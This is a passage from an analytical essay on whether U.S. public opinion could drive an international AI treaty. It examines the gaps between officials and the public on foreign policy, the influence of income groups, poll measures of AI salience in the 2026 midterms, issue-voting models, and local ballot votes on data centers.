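When officials and the public support a policy at different rates, the two groups don't always want opposite things. Page and Jacobs argue that the gap still matters, because if 90 percent of officials and 60 percent of the public want more foreign aid, the typical official probably wants a larger increase than the typical citizen does. That is plausible, but citizens who wanted more aid would still get it.

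Officials and the public held opposite majority views on 26 percent of the questions, which is a more serious kind of disagreement. This happened on 33 percent of economic questions, 28 percent of defense questions and 22 percent of diplomatic ones. On one economic question in 1994, for example, 91 percent of officials favored eliminating tariffs, compared with 40 percent of the public.

Treaties and international organizations are the closest comparison for international AI rules, and the public supported them much more than officials did. The table shows the percentage of each group in favor in 2002.

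| Proposal | Public | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the Kyoto agreement on global warming | 75 | 49 |
| Joining the International Criminal Court | 76 | 45 |
| Joining the treaty that bans landmines | 80 | 56 |
| Strengthening the United Nations | 58 | 16 |

The United States never became a full party to any of the three agreements. The landmine treaty is the most discouraging case for supporters of an AI treaty, because most of the officials favored it too. No president has signed it, and the Senate would have been a further obstacle. Senators' support was 28 points lower than House members' and 31 points lower than administration officials'. The survey included few senators' offices, so the exact differences are uncertain.

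Page and Jacobs examined six prominent issues, including job protection and a stronger United Nations, on which the gap between officials and the public had at some point reached at least 30 points. None of the six gaps was smaller in 2002 than in 1974, although one might expect leaders to persuade the public or give in to it over time. Whether one party controlled both Congress and the White House also made little difference. Officials from both parties were apparently able to disagree with the public for decades with little political harm, perhaps because foreign policy decides few votes.

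These surveys recorded what officials said they wanted, and many of those officials were members of Congress or mid-level civil servants rather than the president's closest advisers. But in 2002, their views on treaties were a fairly good guide to what the government did.

### Whose views officials share

Officials may have been following groups other than the public. In *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?*, Jacobs and Page (2005) used three decades of surveys to compare officials' views with those of business leaders, labor leaders, experts and the public.

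They used regression, a method that estimates how much officials' support for a policy rises with one group's support when the other groups' support stays the same. If business leaders and the public both favor a trade agreement, officials' support for it doesn't show which group influenced them. Separating the groups' influence therefore depends on questions where they disagree. If officials regularly side with business leaders on these questions, the regression will estimate that business leaders have more influence than the public.

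Business leaders with international interests had the strongest and most consistent influence by this measure. Experts came next, though Jacobs and Page note that business may have influenced the experts. Labor had a smaller effect, and the public had considerably less influence than business or experts except under particular conditions. The pattern was much the same for economic, military and diplomatic issues. It also appeared when Jacobs and Page used time lags to account for the order of events, which makes it less likely that officials were simply persuading these groups.

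"Influence" may still be too strong a word. Senior officials, executives and foreign policy experts often went to the same universities, read the same publications and have held one another's jobs, so they could all come to favor a larger NATO without any lobbying. Voters would be equally powerless either way, but the remedies would differ. A rival lobby might weaken business influence, while a shared outlook would probably change only if different people took office.

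Some evidence suggests that these officials, executives and scholars share an outlook. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York discussion group separate from the Chicago Council, brings many of them together. Its positions and the preferences of affluent citizens helped predict the outcomes of 295 foreign policy issues between 1981 and 2002, but the positions of business lobbies did not. Corporations have a large role in the Council, however, so companies may influence foreign policy more through the experts officials trust than through ordinary lobbying.

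### The rich and the middle

In a well-known 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that average citizens in the United States have little or no independent influence on government policy. They analyzed 1,779 poll questions asked between 1981 and 2002, each about a specific change in federal policy, foreign or domestic. For each question, they estimated support among Americans in the middle of the income distribution and among affluent Americans, at about the 90th percentile. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and recorded whether the government made the change within four years.

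Gilens and Page found that average citizens' support was a good predictor of policy when considered alone, but its effect almost disappeared when they also accounted for the preferences of affluent citizens and interest groups. A proposal had about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens favored it. But as support among the affluent rose from 20 to 80 percent, the chance of adoption rose from 18 to 45 percent.

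In *Political Inequality in Affluent Democracies*, Bartels (2017) draws a similar lesson from this and related research. He argues that the strong effects of opinion in earlier studies hide severe inequality in whose opinions governments respond to. If officials mostly follow the affluent, and the affluent usually agree with everyone else, officials will appear to follow everyone.

The same overlap makes the claim hard to prove. Wlezien reviews the criticism, some of it from his own research, in *On Policy Responsiveness*. Majorities of affluent and middle-income people agreed on more than 90 percent of the 1,779 questions, and their levels of support differed by less than 6 points on average. When two groups' views are so similar, a regression has little information to separate their influence, and a small error in measuring either group's views can cause one group's influence to be attributed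 to the other. Omar Bashir used simulations to show that Gilens and Page's method could greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people.

Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien looked only at questions on which affluent and middle-income majorities disagreed. The affluent got their way only 53 percent of the time. Their advantage was larger when they wanted policy to change. The government adopted 36 percent of the changes that the affluent favored and the middle opposed, compared with 26 percent of those that the middle favored and the affluent opposed.

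Recent work has mostly supported a small advantage for the better-off. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell found one in many other countries in 2024, so American checks and balances are probably not the cause. Some of the measured advantage may not be real, because many polls offer no "don't know" option. Mads Elkjær and Wlezien showed in 2025 that the resulting guesses can make income groups look further apart than they are. Peter Enns has argued that officials may also share the views of the better-off without responding to them more.

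The critics have the better case on whether the rich dominate policy. But as Wlezien points out, even if middle-income and affluent people each got their way half the time when they disagreed, that would be evidence against the view that the middle controls policy. If it did, the affluent would never win those disagreements.

For an AI treaty, this dispute about income may matter less than the fact that most of the changes the public wanted among the 1,779 questions did not happen. The government made a change within four years only about 30 percent of the time when a narrow majority favored it, and about 43 percent of the time when 80 percent of the public did. American government has so many points at which someone can stop a proposal that changes often fail even when both rich and middle-income Americans support them.

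### What "rarely" means in numbers

Majorities of American foreign policy officials and of the public were on the same side for about three quarters of the Chicago Council questions. However, public support seems to rarely bring about a change in foreign policy that would not otherwise have happened.

Gilens and Page's figures give a rough estimate of how rarely public support changes policy. If 80 percent of the public supported each of 100 proposed policy changes, the government would adopt about 43 of them within four years. It would adopt about 30 if only a narrow majority were in favor, so the extra support seems to add 13. This estimate attributes the whole difference to the public, although the affluent favored many of the same changes. Under Gilens and Page's own model, almost none of the difference is due to average citizens, while their critics would attribute more of it to average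 citizens.

The proposals in that calculation covered every kind of federal policy and were prominent enough for pollsters to ask about. The public probably has less effect on a foreign policy proposal that few voters follow, because opinion generally matters less on issues that get little attention and because foreign policy officials seem to listen mainly to other people. Nobody has measured the rate for such proposals. A reasonable guess is that raising support from a narrow majority to 80 percent would change the outcome in fewer than 10 cases out of 100. The number is probably lower for treaties, which need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, as most of the 1,779 proposals did not.

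## How salience is measured and where AI ranks

Governments probably follow majority opinion more closely on issues that voters care about, so the public's influence on AI policy depends partly on where AI ranks among voters' concerns. Polls from 2026 seem to disagree sharply about that ranking. When exit pollsters asked midterm voters on November 3 how much AI and data centers had influenced their choice for Congress, 56 percent called the issue crucial or major. In a survey after the elections, 1 percent said AI had driven their vote.

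Both figures can be right, because the pollsters measured different things. Most American voters care about AI when a pollster brings it up, but very few put it ahead of the cost of living or corruption. Their concerns are also mostly domestic, and often local.

### Ways of measuring salience

The oldest method is to ask an open-ended question. Since the 1930s, Gallup has regularly asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Interviewers suggest no answers, so people tend to name whatever is already on their minds.

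For *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked registered voters in July 2026 which one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Twenty-nine percent named an economic issue, 9 percent government ethics and reform, 7 percent immigration and 5 percent health care. Foreign policy and Donald Trump each got 4 percent. AI was not among the answers that at least 4 percent of voters gave.

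An open question that allows one answer can miss issues that people consider important but not most important. If AI were every voter's second most important issue, it would score zero. Before September 11, 2001, hardly anyone told Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem, but 46 percent did that October. Results also depend on how researchers sort the answers. The answer "AI is taking our jobs" could be counted under either technology or unemployment.

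Pollsters can instead offer a list, which reminds people of issues they might have forgotten but still makes them choose. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1 percent chose AI. Housing also got 1 percent, but that is little evidence that Americans don't care about it, since people who struggle with the rent may well have chosen a broader item about prices. And 1 percent of this sample is only about 15 people, too few to show which of the least-chosen issues comes last.

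Asking people to rate each issue separately produces much higher numbers. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May. Forty percent said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent said it was very urgent. A voter can call AI regulation urgent and say the same about border security, hospital costs and the national debt, without deciding which should come first.

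Ratings may also rise because a question puts a worry into people's heads. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from a polling firm that works with Democrats, reports that 56 percent of Americans in March 2026 said they were concerned that they or a family member would lose their job in the next year because of AI. Only 52 percent said so when another question in the same set asked about job loss without giving a cause. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since job losses from any cause include those from AI. Mentioning AI apparently made the danger easier to imagine.

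A forced ranking puts a set of issues in order. Few people could sort dozens of issues at once, so pollsters often show people a few at a time and calculate the order from many such choices. Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues. Such a ranking can register issues that come second or tenth for most people, but it doesn't show how far apart the issues are. AI could be almost level with the 20th issue or far behind it. AI's position also depends on which other issues the pollster includes, since listing ten separate economic worries could push it down ten places.

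Finally, pollsters can ask people after an election what decided their vote. This comes closest to what a politician wants to know, but it assumes that voters know why they voted as they did. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

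The nurse in Ohio who favors an AI treaty could answer all of these questions honestly and still seem to have different priorities each time. She might call AI regulation very urgent, name hospital staffing in response to an open-ended question, choose prices from a list, and say after voting that AI was a major factor in her decision.

### The 56 percent and the 1 percent

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that in the NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor and 33 percent called them a major one, for a total of 56 percent. The totals for the other four issues were higher, at 90 percent for corruption, 89 for the cost of living, 74 for the war in Iran and 73 for immigration enforcement. The five totals add up to 382 percent, so the average voter described nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major.

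The 1 percent figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its chief executive, Brent Buchanan, told a webinar on November 10 that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). His remark doesn't give the question's exact wording, but it suggests that voters had to choose one answer, or at most a few, from a list.

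Even leading issues score low when people can name only one. In Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2025), conducted a year before the midterms, inflation and the economy ranked first, with 23 percent of voters naming it as their top concern. Health care and threats to democracy followed with 14 percent each. All the other issues together accounted for about half of voters.

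In a group of 100 voters that matched both results, 23 would call AI and data centers crucial in the exit poll, and another 33 would call them major. If they could give only one answer, one of them would choose AI, so at least 22 of the 23 who called it crucial would choose something else, such as prices or corruption. The two results are consistent because a person can find several things crucial and still have one that matters most.

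Other issues show the same drop. In the Navigator Research survey, 15 percent of voters chose corruption as the top priority and 2 percent chose the conflict with Iran, compared with 90 and 74 percent in the exit poll's ratings. The surveys were six months apart and covered different voters, so the exact differences mean little. But corruption ranked above Iran, and Iran above AI, in both surveys, which suggests that the choice of method mainly affects the size of the numbers, not the order.

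The difference in labels probably matters too. Exit pollsters asked about AI and data centers together, while Buchanan spoke only of AI. A voter who blamed a data center for a high electricity bill might have called data centers a major factor and then chosen the cost of living from Cygnal's list. In August, Cygnal's own *What Is a Populist?* (2026) had named data centers among the forces shaping the midterm electorate.

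Even when polls named data centers, few voters put them first. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3 percent said AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country. Lundry describes a poll of 1,952 registered voters by the firm TrueDot on October 29, in which 3 percent said data centers mattered most to their vote, putting them 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot poll and has an obvious interest in data centers looking unimportant, but NBC News got the same percentage in a poll that OpenAI did not fund.

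The exit poll result also has support from the AP Voter Poll, a separate survey in which about one in four voters considered AI data centers crucial. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. The CBS report is weaker support because CBS and NBC have long shared exit poll interviews through a consortium of networks.

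### How many votes AI affected

TrueDot also ran an experiment that helps show how much the rating method inflates importance. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only the 33 percent who said yes went on to rate how much.

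A 24-point gap between two random halves of a sample this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the wording must explain most of it. People who hear "how much" may assume that some influence is the normal answer. The yes-or-no question could push slightly the other way, because a voter for whom data centers mattered a little can say no. The true share is probably between the two figures and, in my judgment, nearer to a third than a half.

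Even the 33 percent figure doesn't measure how many votes data centers changed, because a lifelong Democrat who voted for another Democrat can sincerely say that data centers influenced the choice. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed having a data center in their community, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Asking people what drove their vote can also understate how much they care about an issue, since an issue can hardly decide a vote between candidates who agree on it. The magazine Reason suggests that this happened in 2026, when candidates of both parties turned against data centers and Democrats found it harder to stand out by opposing them. Daniller and colleagues found that 51 percent of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of the survey's twelve policy areas and well above the 33 percent for the budget deficit.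 Some voters may have cared about AI but left it out of their decision because neither candidate offered what they wanted.

### AI's position during 2026

The table lists the main American results by date. Some pollsters asked about AI and others about data centers, so the results are only roughly comparable.

| Date (2026) | Poll | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March | Blue Rose Research | Ranking of 39 issues | AI 29th |
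| May | Navigator Research | One choice from a list | AI 1% |
| May | Fox News | Rating of urgency | AI regulation 77% extremely or very urgent |
| July | Daniller and colleagues | Open question | AI not among answers at 4% or more |
| October | NBC News | Most important issue | AI data centers 3% |
| October | TrueDot | Most important issue in vote | Data centers 3% |
| November | NBC News exit poll | Rating as a factor in vote | AI and data centers 56% crucial or major |
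| November | Cygnal | What drove the vote | AI 1% |

Fox News and Navigator Research both interviewed voters in May, yet their results differ by 76 points, which no change in the news could explain. Readers therefore need to know how a new figure for the importance of AI was measured before they can conclude that public concern has risen or fallen.

There is decent evidence that AI has become more salient. Blue Rose Research found that it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, though an issue near the bottom has a lot of room to rise. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion in the same ranking. But a ranking of average importance can miss how strongly some voters care about an issue. Guns and abortion have large issue publics whose members have voted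 on them for decades, so ranking above abortion doesn't make AI a more powerful election issue.

Politicians also acted as if AI had become important. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centers between January and early September, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) describes a survey of 3,000 midterm voters, who favored more regulation to protect against AI's risks by 48 points but preferred the progressive position on lowering costs by only 16. Yet costs mattered more to their votes. Similarly, almost none of Cygnal's respondents said AI had driven their vote, but they placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

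### Bills, jobs and control

Much of the concern about AI in the 2026 elections was about data centers, which people oppose more when they are nearby. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. An agreement with China about training AI models is a much less local issue.

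When TrueDot asked voters what concerned them about data centers, the most common answer was higher electricity bills, at 23 percent, followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid, at 15 percent each, and water use, at 13 percent. In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bill. Kennedy (2026) found in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* that concern about energy costs and the environment had grown since January, although many people were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them.

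Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* attributes the opposition to local costs and noise rather than hostility to AI. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same webinar as Buchanan, took objections about bills and water seriously but thought that wider anxieties about AI also affected how people saw the data centers.

Buchanan's focus groups give Persily some support. Participants called data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Worry about bills alone doesn't explain these remarks. But focus groups are small, and in the TrueDot poll only about one voter in seven named AI harms as the main concern. Wider unease about AI probably added to the opposition but wasn't its main cause.

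Some of the anger was about politicians not listening. In the TrueDot poll, 28 percent said this had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the data centers. A mayor could address that complaint by holding a public hearing, without changing AI policy.

More people worry about jobs than about bills when pollsters ask about them directly. Blue Rose Research found that 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. Given a choice, 58 percent wanted the government to put help for displaced workers first, even if that limited tech companies' profits, while 20 percent preferred incentives to help America outcompete the rest of the world. The wording of the second option probably lowered its support, because it included a warning that companies might profit while eliminating American jobs.

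International rules would do the most to address the fear that people will lose control of AI, because a dangerous system built in one country could harm people in others. That fear is common. Blue Rose Research found in January 2026 that 69 percent of respondents thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful to people. But these are opinions about a hypothetical future, and the polls that made voters choose between issues did not separate loss of control from other concerns about AI.

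The concerns that voters feel most directly have domestic remedies. State regulators can make data centers pay more of the cost of new power lines, towns can refuse to rezone land, and Congress can fund help for workers who lose their jobs. Politicians could do all of this and satisfy many voters who say AI matters to them, without negotiating with another government.

### No measure for international rules

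No published poll appears to have measured the salience of international AI rules. Fox News came close in May, when it asked voters how urgent it was for the federal government to regulate AI. It also asked about working with other countries, but only which approach voters favored, and 51 percent chose coordinating with other countries while 49 percent chose acting independently.

The even split partly hides disagreement between the parties. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently. The lack of an overall American preference in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment could come from opposing views canceling out as well as from indifference. The experiment shows how much international scope matters when people choose between AI proposals, but not how much it matters compared with wages or health care.

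Existing polls suggest that the share of Americans who put international AI rules first is very likely below 1 percent. Pollsters would probably count someone whose top issue was an AI treaty under AI or foreign policy. AI got 1 percent in the Navigator Research survey, and most of those voters could easily have been thinking of jobs or data centers. Foreign policy as a whole got 4 percent in July, in a year when the United States was at war with Iran. Many more Americans might call international AI rules important if a pollster asked them to rate the issue by itself.

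Pollsters could measure fairly cheaply how much voters care about an international agreement to limit AI. They could include it in their lists of issues, separately from data centers and domestic AI regulation. They could also repeat TrueDot's experiment and ask half the sample whether a candidate's position on such an agreement would affect their vote at all. The same questions would be useful in Germany, Brazil and the other countries where people prefer international rules, because nobody seems to have measured whether voters there care enough to press their governments for such rules.

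## Why views on foreign policy decide few votes

People who care about an issue won't necessarily vote on it. An issue decides someone's vote only if the candidates differ on it and that difference outweighs the voter's other reasons for preferring one of them. Most foreign policy questions don't meet these conditions, though wars often do. If a policy's opponents are more willing to vote on it than its supporters, a politician can lose votes by siding with a large majority.

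In the 2026 midterms, voters in dozens of communities could decide on data centers separately from other issues, and they almost always voted against the industry. In races for Congress, voters had to weigh AI together with prices, the war with Iran and party loyalty in a single choice, and AI's effect is much harder to find.

### When an issue changes a vote

Issue voting means choosing a candidate because of the candidate's position on an issue. In a simple model, an issue changes someone's vote only if

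weight × perceived difference > existing preference

- **Weight** is how much the issue matters to the voter when choosing between candidates.
- **Perceived difference** is how much closer one candidate seems to the voter's own position than the other does. A real difference that the voter has never heard of counts as zero.
- **Existing preference** is how much the voter favors the other candidate for all remaining reasons, such as party, the economy and character.

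Suppose the nurse in Ohio and her brother both want an AI treaty but prefer a Senate candidate who opposes it. On an invented scale, they prefer him by 20 points on everything else and his opponent by 8 points on the treaty. The nurse gives the treaty a weight of 1, so it counts for 8 points and she stays with her candidate. Her brother gives it a weight of 5, so it counts for 40 points and he switches. If the candidate then promised unspecified "guardrails" and the brother came to see a difference of only 3 points on the treaty, it would count for 15 points and he would switch back.

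Because the model multiplies weight by difference, an issue has no effect on the vote of someone who sees no difference between the candidates on it, however much that voter cares. Strong party loyalty can also outweigh an issue. If the brother preferred his candidate by 100 points, as a lifelong party supporter might, the treaty would not change his vote even at its highest value.

Voters often have a strong existing preference for one candidate because a single vote covers so many issues. Besley and Coate (2008), in *Issue unbundling via citizens initiatives*, argue that policy on one issue can therefore differ from what most people want even when candidates compete for votes. For example, 70 percent of voters might favor a treaty while 55 percent prefer a candidate who opposes it because they like her plan to lower prices. If nearly all of her supporters care more about prices than about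 the treaty, she wins and the treaty fails, even without any deception or miscounting.

### How siding with the majority can lose votes

In another invented example, 70,000 of a state's 100,000 voters favor international AI rules and 30,000 oppose them. One Senate candidate supports the rules and her rival opposes them. Few people on either side would change their vote over the issue, but opponents are three times as likely to.

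| Group | Voters | Share who would switch | Effect on her votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 70,000 | 2% | +1,400 |
| Opponents | 30,000 | 6% | −1,800 |
| Total | 100,000 | | −400 |

The candidate loses 400 votes by taking the more popular position. Her rival gains those votes, so the gap between the two candidates changes by 800.

She would break even if 1,800 of the 70,000 supporters, or about 2.6 percent, switched to her. Persuading another 0.6 percent of supporters to vote on the issue would therefore be enough. If the switching rates stayed at 2 and 6 percent, support would have to rise from 70 to 75 percent for her to break even, because supporters must outnumber opponents three to one when opponents are three times as likely to switch.

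The real dispute over gun permits is similar. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, support for requiring a police permit to buy a gun has never fallen below 70 percent since 1972, yet Congress has not required one. Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Attitude-action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control*, found that opponents were much more likely than supporters to have written letters or given money. Supporters reported slightly stronger feelings, which contradicted a common explanation that opponents feel more strongly.

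*The Gun Control Paradox* describes a 2011 repeat of the study, in which 57 percent favored permits and 43 percent opposed them. Supporters again said they felt more strongly, while opponents put more weight on a congressional candidate's position. Thirteen percent of opponents had both written to an official and given money to an organization concerned with the issue, compared with 3 percent of supporters. In a group of 1,000 people, about 56 opponents and 17 supporters would have done both. A member of Congress who judged opinion by the mail would think that most people opposed permits.

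About a third of the most active opponents belonged to the National Rifle Association, compared with 4 percent of the other opponents. The association probably turned some members' opinions into action, although people already inclined to act may also have been more likely to join. Asking people how strongly they feel is therefore a poor way for AI polls to measure intensity, and asking what they have done is better.

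### Senators near an election

Senators seem to respond to such minorities when they need their votes. Senators serve six-year terms, and about a third face an election every two years, so when a bill comes to a vote, some are close to an election while others are years away. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) used this difference to test whether an approaching election changes how senators vote.

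As elections approached, Democratic senators became more likely to vote for gun rights and Republican senators more likely to vote for environmental protection. Senators who were retiring or held safe seats showed no such shift. The shift also appeared only in states where the group committed to the issue was medium-sized, which makes sense because a tiny group can't decide an election and a very large one always has the senator's attention. Approaching elections had no effect on votes about abortion, which has committed minorities of similar strength on both sides.

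In 2017, fewer than 2 percent of Americans told Gallup that gun control was the country's most important problem, and fewer than 3 percent named the environment. The similarly low figures for AI in 2026 therefore don't rule out a committed minority influencing senators.

The environmental result is more encouraging for supporters of international AI rules, because that minority wanted more regulation. But a senator could satisfy environmental voters with a single vote on a bill already before the Senate. There is no AI treaty to vote on, and a senator can't negotiate one.

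It isn't clear whether supporters or opponents of international AI rules have the more committed minority. Opponents have no mass membership group comparable to the National Rifle Association, and in the AP-NORC poll only 8 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too slowly. The companies and investors with the most to lose have a lot of money but few votes. However, a treaty could provoke people who dislike international institutions and have never thought much about AI.

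### Foreign policy when candidates differ

Early studies found that foreign policy had little effect on American elections. A 1966 study that Aldrich and colleagues describe in their review found it important only in 1952 and 1964, and even then voters mentioned international matters only a quarter as often as domestic ones. Aldrich and colleagues attribute much of this to how little the candidates differed. From the 1940s to the 1960s, both parties wanted to contain the Soviet Union and argued mainly about how.

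The Vietnam War, a major issue in both 1968 and 1972, shows how much the candidates' positions matter. In 1968 Richard Nixon offered a vague plan to end the war, and Hubert Humphrey promised to continue President Johnson's policies. Voters disagreed widely about where each man stood, and many assumed that the candidate they already liked shared their view. In 1972 George McGovern promised to bring the troops home within six months, and large majorities saw that he was more opposed to the war than Nixon. Vietnam influenced votes more than any other issue that year. Nixon still won by a landslide, so offering voters a clear choice on the war did not help McGovern.

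*Foreign Affairs and Issue Voting* (Aldrich, Sullivan and Borgida, 1989) found similar effects in Ronald Reagan's 1980 and 1984 presidential campaigns. Large majorities of voters could describe their own and the candidates' positions on foreign policy, where they saw larger differences between the candidates than on domestic policy. Their foreign policy views affected their votes at least as much as their domestic views did.

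This is good evidence that voters can use foreign policy to choose between candidates, but weaker evidence that they usually do, because the surveys asked about the Soviet Union, defense spending and nuclear weapons, which were already prominent issues. Researchers later studied a wider range of foreign policy goals in the 2000 election. A goal influenced votes most among people who cared strongly about it, and when the candidates took clearly different positions on it.

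Trade agreements are probably a closer comparison for international AI rules than the Cold War is. They are technical and take years to negotiate, and most people feel no direct effect from them. *Trade Policy is Back in the News* (Guisinger, 2020) reports on a survey of 36,501 adults around the 2006 midterms. Only 31 percent correctly identified their senators' position on CAFTA, a trade agreement with Central American countries. Between 44 and 58 percent did so for votes on six other subjects, including Iraq, abortion and the minimum wage. Some of the 31 percent probably guessed, so the share who knew may have been lower.

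Agreeing with a senator about the Central American Free Trade Agreement changed the probability of voting for that senator by only 5 percentage points, compared with 30 points for agreeing about a timetable for leaving Iraq. Party loyalty may explain some of the difference, since Democrats and Republicans disagreed sharply about Iraq in 2006. But only one of the 36,501 people asked to name the country's most important problem gave an answer specifically about trade.

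Some politicians seem to have taken advantage of this. In 2012 the consumer group Public Citizen identified six Republican members of Congress who were running ads against trade liberalization, although they had supported every major trade agreement that came up while they were in office.

More than 60 percent of Americans in Guisinger's surveys thought trade hurt US employment, but over 70 percent said it made no difference to their own job or that they didn't know its effect. Many people could likewise support AI treaties for the country's sake without thinking the treaties mattered much to their own lives.

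Trade became much more prominent after Donald Trump campaigned on it in 2016, but voters did not necessarily become better at holding politicians to their promises. Guisinger surveyed 1,000 Americans before and after Trump's trip to China in 2017. Accusations that he had broken his promise of more protection against Chinese competition had little effect on his supporters. By then trade had become a partisan issue, and their loyalty to Trump seems to have shaped their views on trade more than the reverse.

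### Wars are different

Wars are easier to vote on than treaties because the president orders the fighting, the news reports the deaths, and voters can judge the result without understanding the strategy. The political scientist John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell with the logarithm of the number of casualties, so a rise from 100 to 1,000 casualties reduced support about as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. Later research found that support also depends on a war's purpose and its chances of success.

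Even in wartime, foreign policy does not decide every vote. In 2004, about a third of voters said foreign policy mattered most in their choice for president, according to research that Aldrich and colleagues review. Among those voters, views on the invasion of Iraq affected the vote more than views on who would handle the economy better. Views on Iraq had little effect among people who were more concerned about economic or social issues.

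The 2026 midterms took place during a war with Iran. ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026) reports that 34 percent of voters called the war crucial to their vote. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' losses, while Trump said he would "do it again".

*Exit Poll* (Thies, 2026) reports that 63 percent of voters in the NBC News exit poll called military action against Iran the wrong decision, and 82 percent of those voters chose Democrats. Of the 37 percent who called it the right decision, 91 percent voted for Republicans. Most of these people would probably have voted for the same party without a war, and many will have judged the war by which party started it, so these figures probably overstate how much the war changed votes.

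The same figures show how often other reasons for choosing a party outweighed a voter's view of the war. Sixteen percent of those who thought the war was wrong, or about one in ten of all voters, voted Republican anyway. Only about 3 percent of all voters thought the war was right and voted for a Democrat.

Other evidence points to the cost of living as voters' main concern. CBS News (2026) found that people who thought the economy was bad, or that their own finances had worsened, favored Democrats for the House. Vespa (2026), in *Was the Iran War a Top 2026 Midterm Issue?*, cites later polling in which living costs were voters' top concern. In a March poll reported by Caldwell (2026), in *What's on Voters' Minds?*, 24 percent named the economy as the most important issue. Neither Iran nor foreign policy alone exceeded that share, though together they drew 29 percent. The two explanations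 may also overlap, since a war in the Persian Gulf can raise fuel prices, and a voter angry about those prices might blame both the war and the economy.

Republicans probably lost votes because of the war, though nobody can say how many. The losses didn't immediately change the policy. *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump’s Iran war* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from a week after the election, in which 71 percent of Americans wanted Congress to pass legislation ending the conflict.

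Voters see no casualty reports when a president declines to negotiate an AI treaty. If an AI disaster happened later, they would blame that decision only if they believed the treaty would have prevented the disaster.

### One question on the ballot

A ballot measure removes most obstacles in the issue-voting model. Voters don't have to weigh the issue against a party or a candidate's other policies, and the two options are clearly different. Even people who care only a little about data centers will vote according to their view of them. A mild supporter's vote also counts as much as a passionate opponent's, provided that both turn out. In the invented example, international rules would pass a direct vote by 70,000 to 30,000, although a Senate candidate would lose 400 votes by supporting them.

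On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers. The industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). It won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centers.

Ohio had 21 of the data center measures and Illinois had seven. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio communities banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts of power, and that five others, including Piqua, banned all data centers. Piqua's residents also voted to recall their mayor and two city commissioners, who had supported a $1 billion data center that Meta planned. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Some of the Illinois questions were advisory and had no legal force.

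Measures usually reach the ballot in communities where a project is planned or residents have already organized against one, so 40 out of 41 overstates how often the industry would lose elsewhere. But 76 percent of voters in the NBC News exit poll said they would oppose a new data center in their own community, so the industry would probably lose in many other places too.

Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the rejections of data centers to anger over utility costs and pollution, so they also aren't votes for AI regulation. Someone who uses AI every day and wants America to win the AI race with China could easily vote to keep a noisy data center out of town.

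A separate vote can draw public attention to a foreign policy issue, as Central America's trade agreement with the United States shows. Fewer than a third of Americans knew how their senators had voted on it. In 2007 Costa Rica held a national referendum on the same agreement alone, and 59 percent of adult citizens voted. The agreement passed narrowly. Costa Ricans had far more reason to pay attention, because trade with the United States matters a great deal to their small country. But they also got to vote on the agreement themselves, which Americans never did.

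### AI in the races for governor and Congress

Several candidates who campaigned against data centers won important races. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to pause data center construction until the state passed new laws on water, electricity and air. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers". Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, treats hostility to data centers as the election's clearest lesson, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says this hostility helped shape key races.

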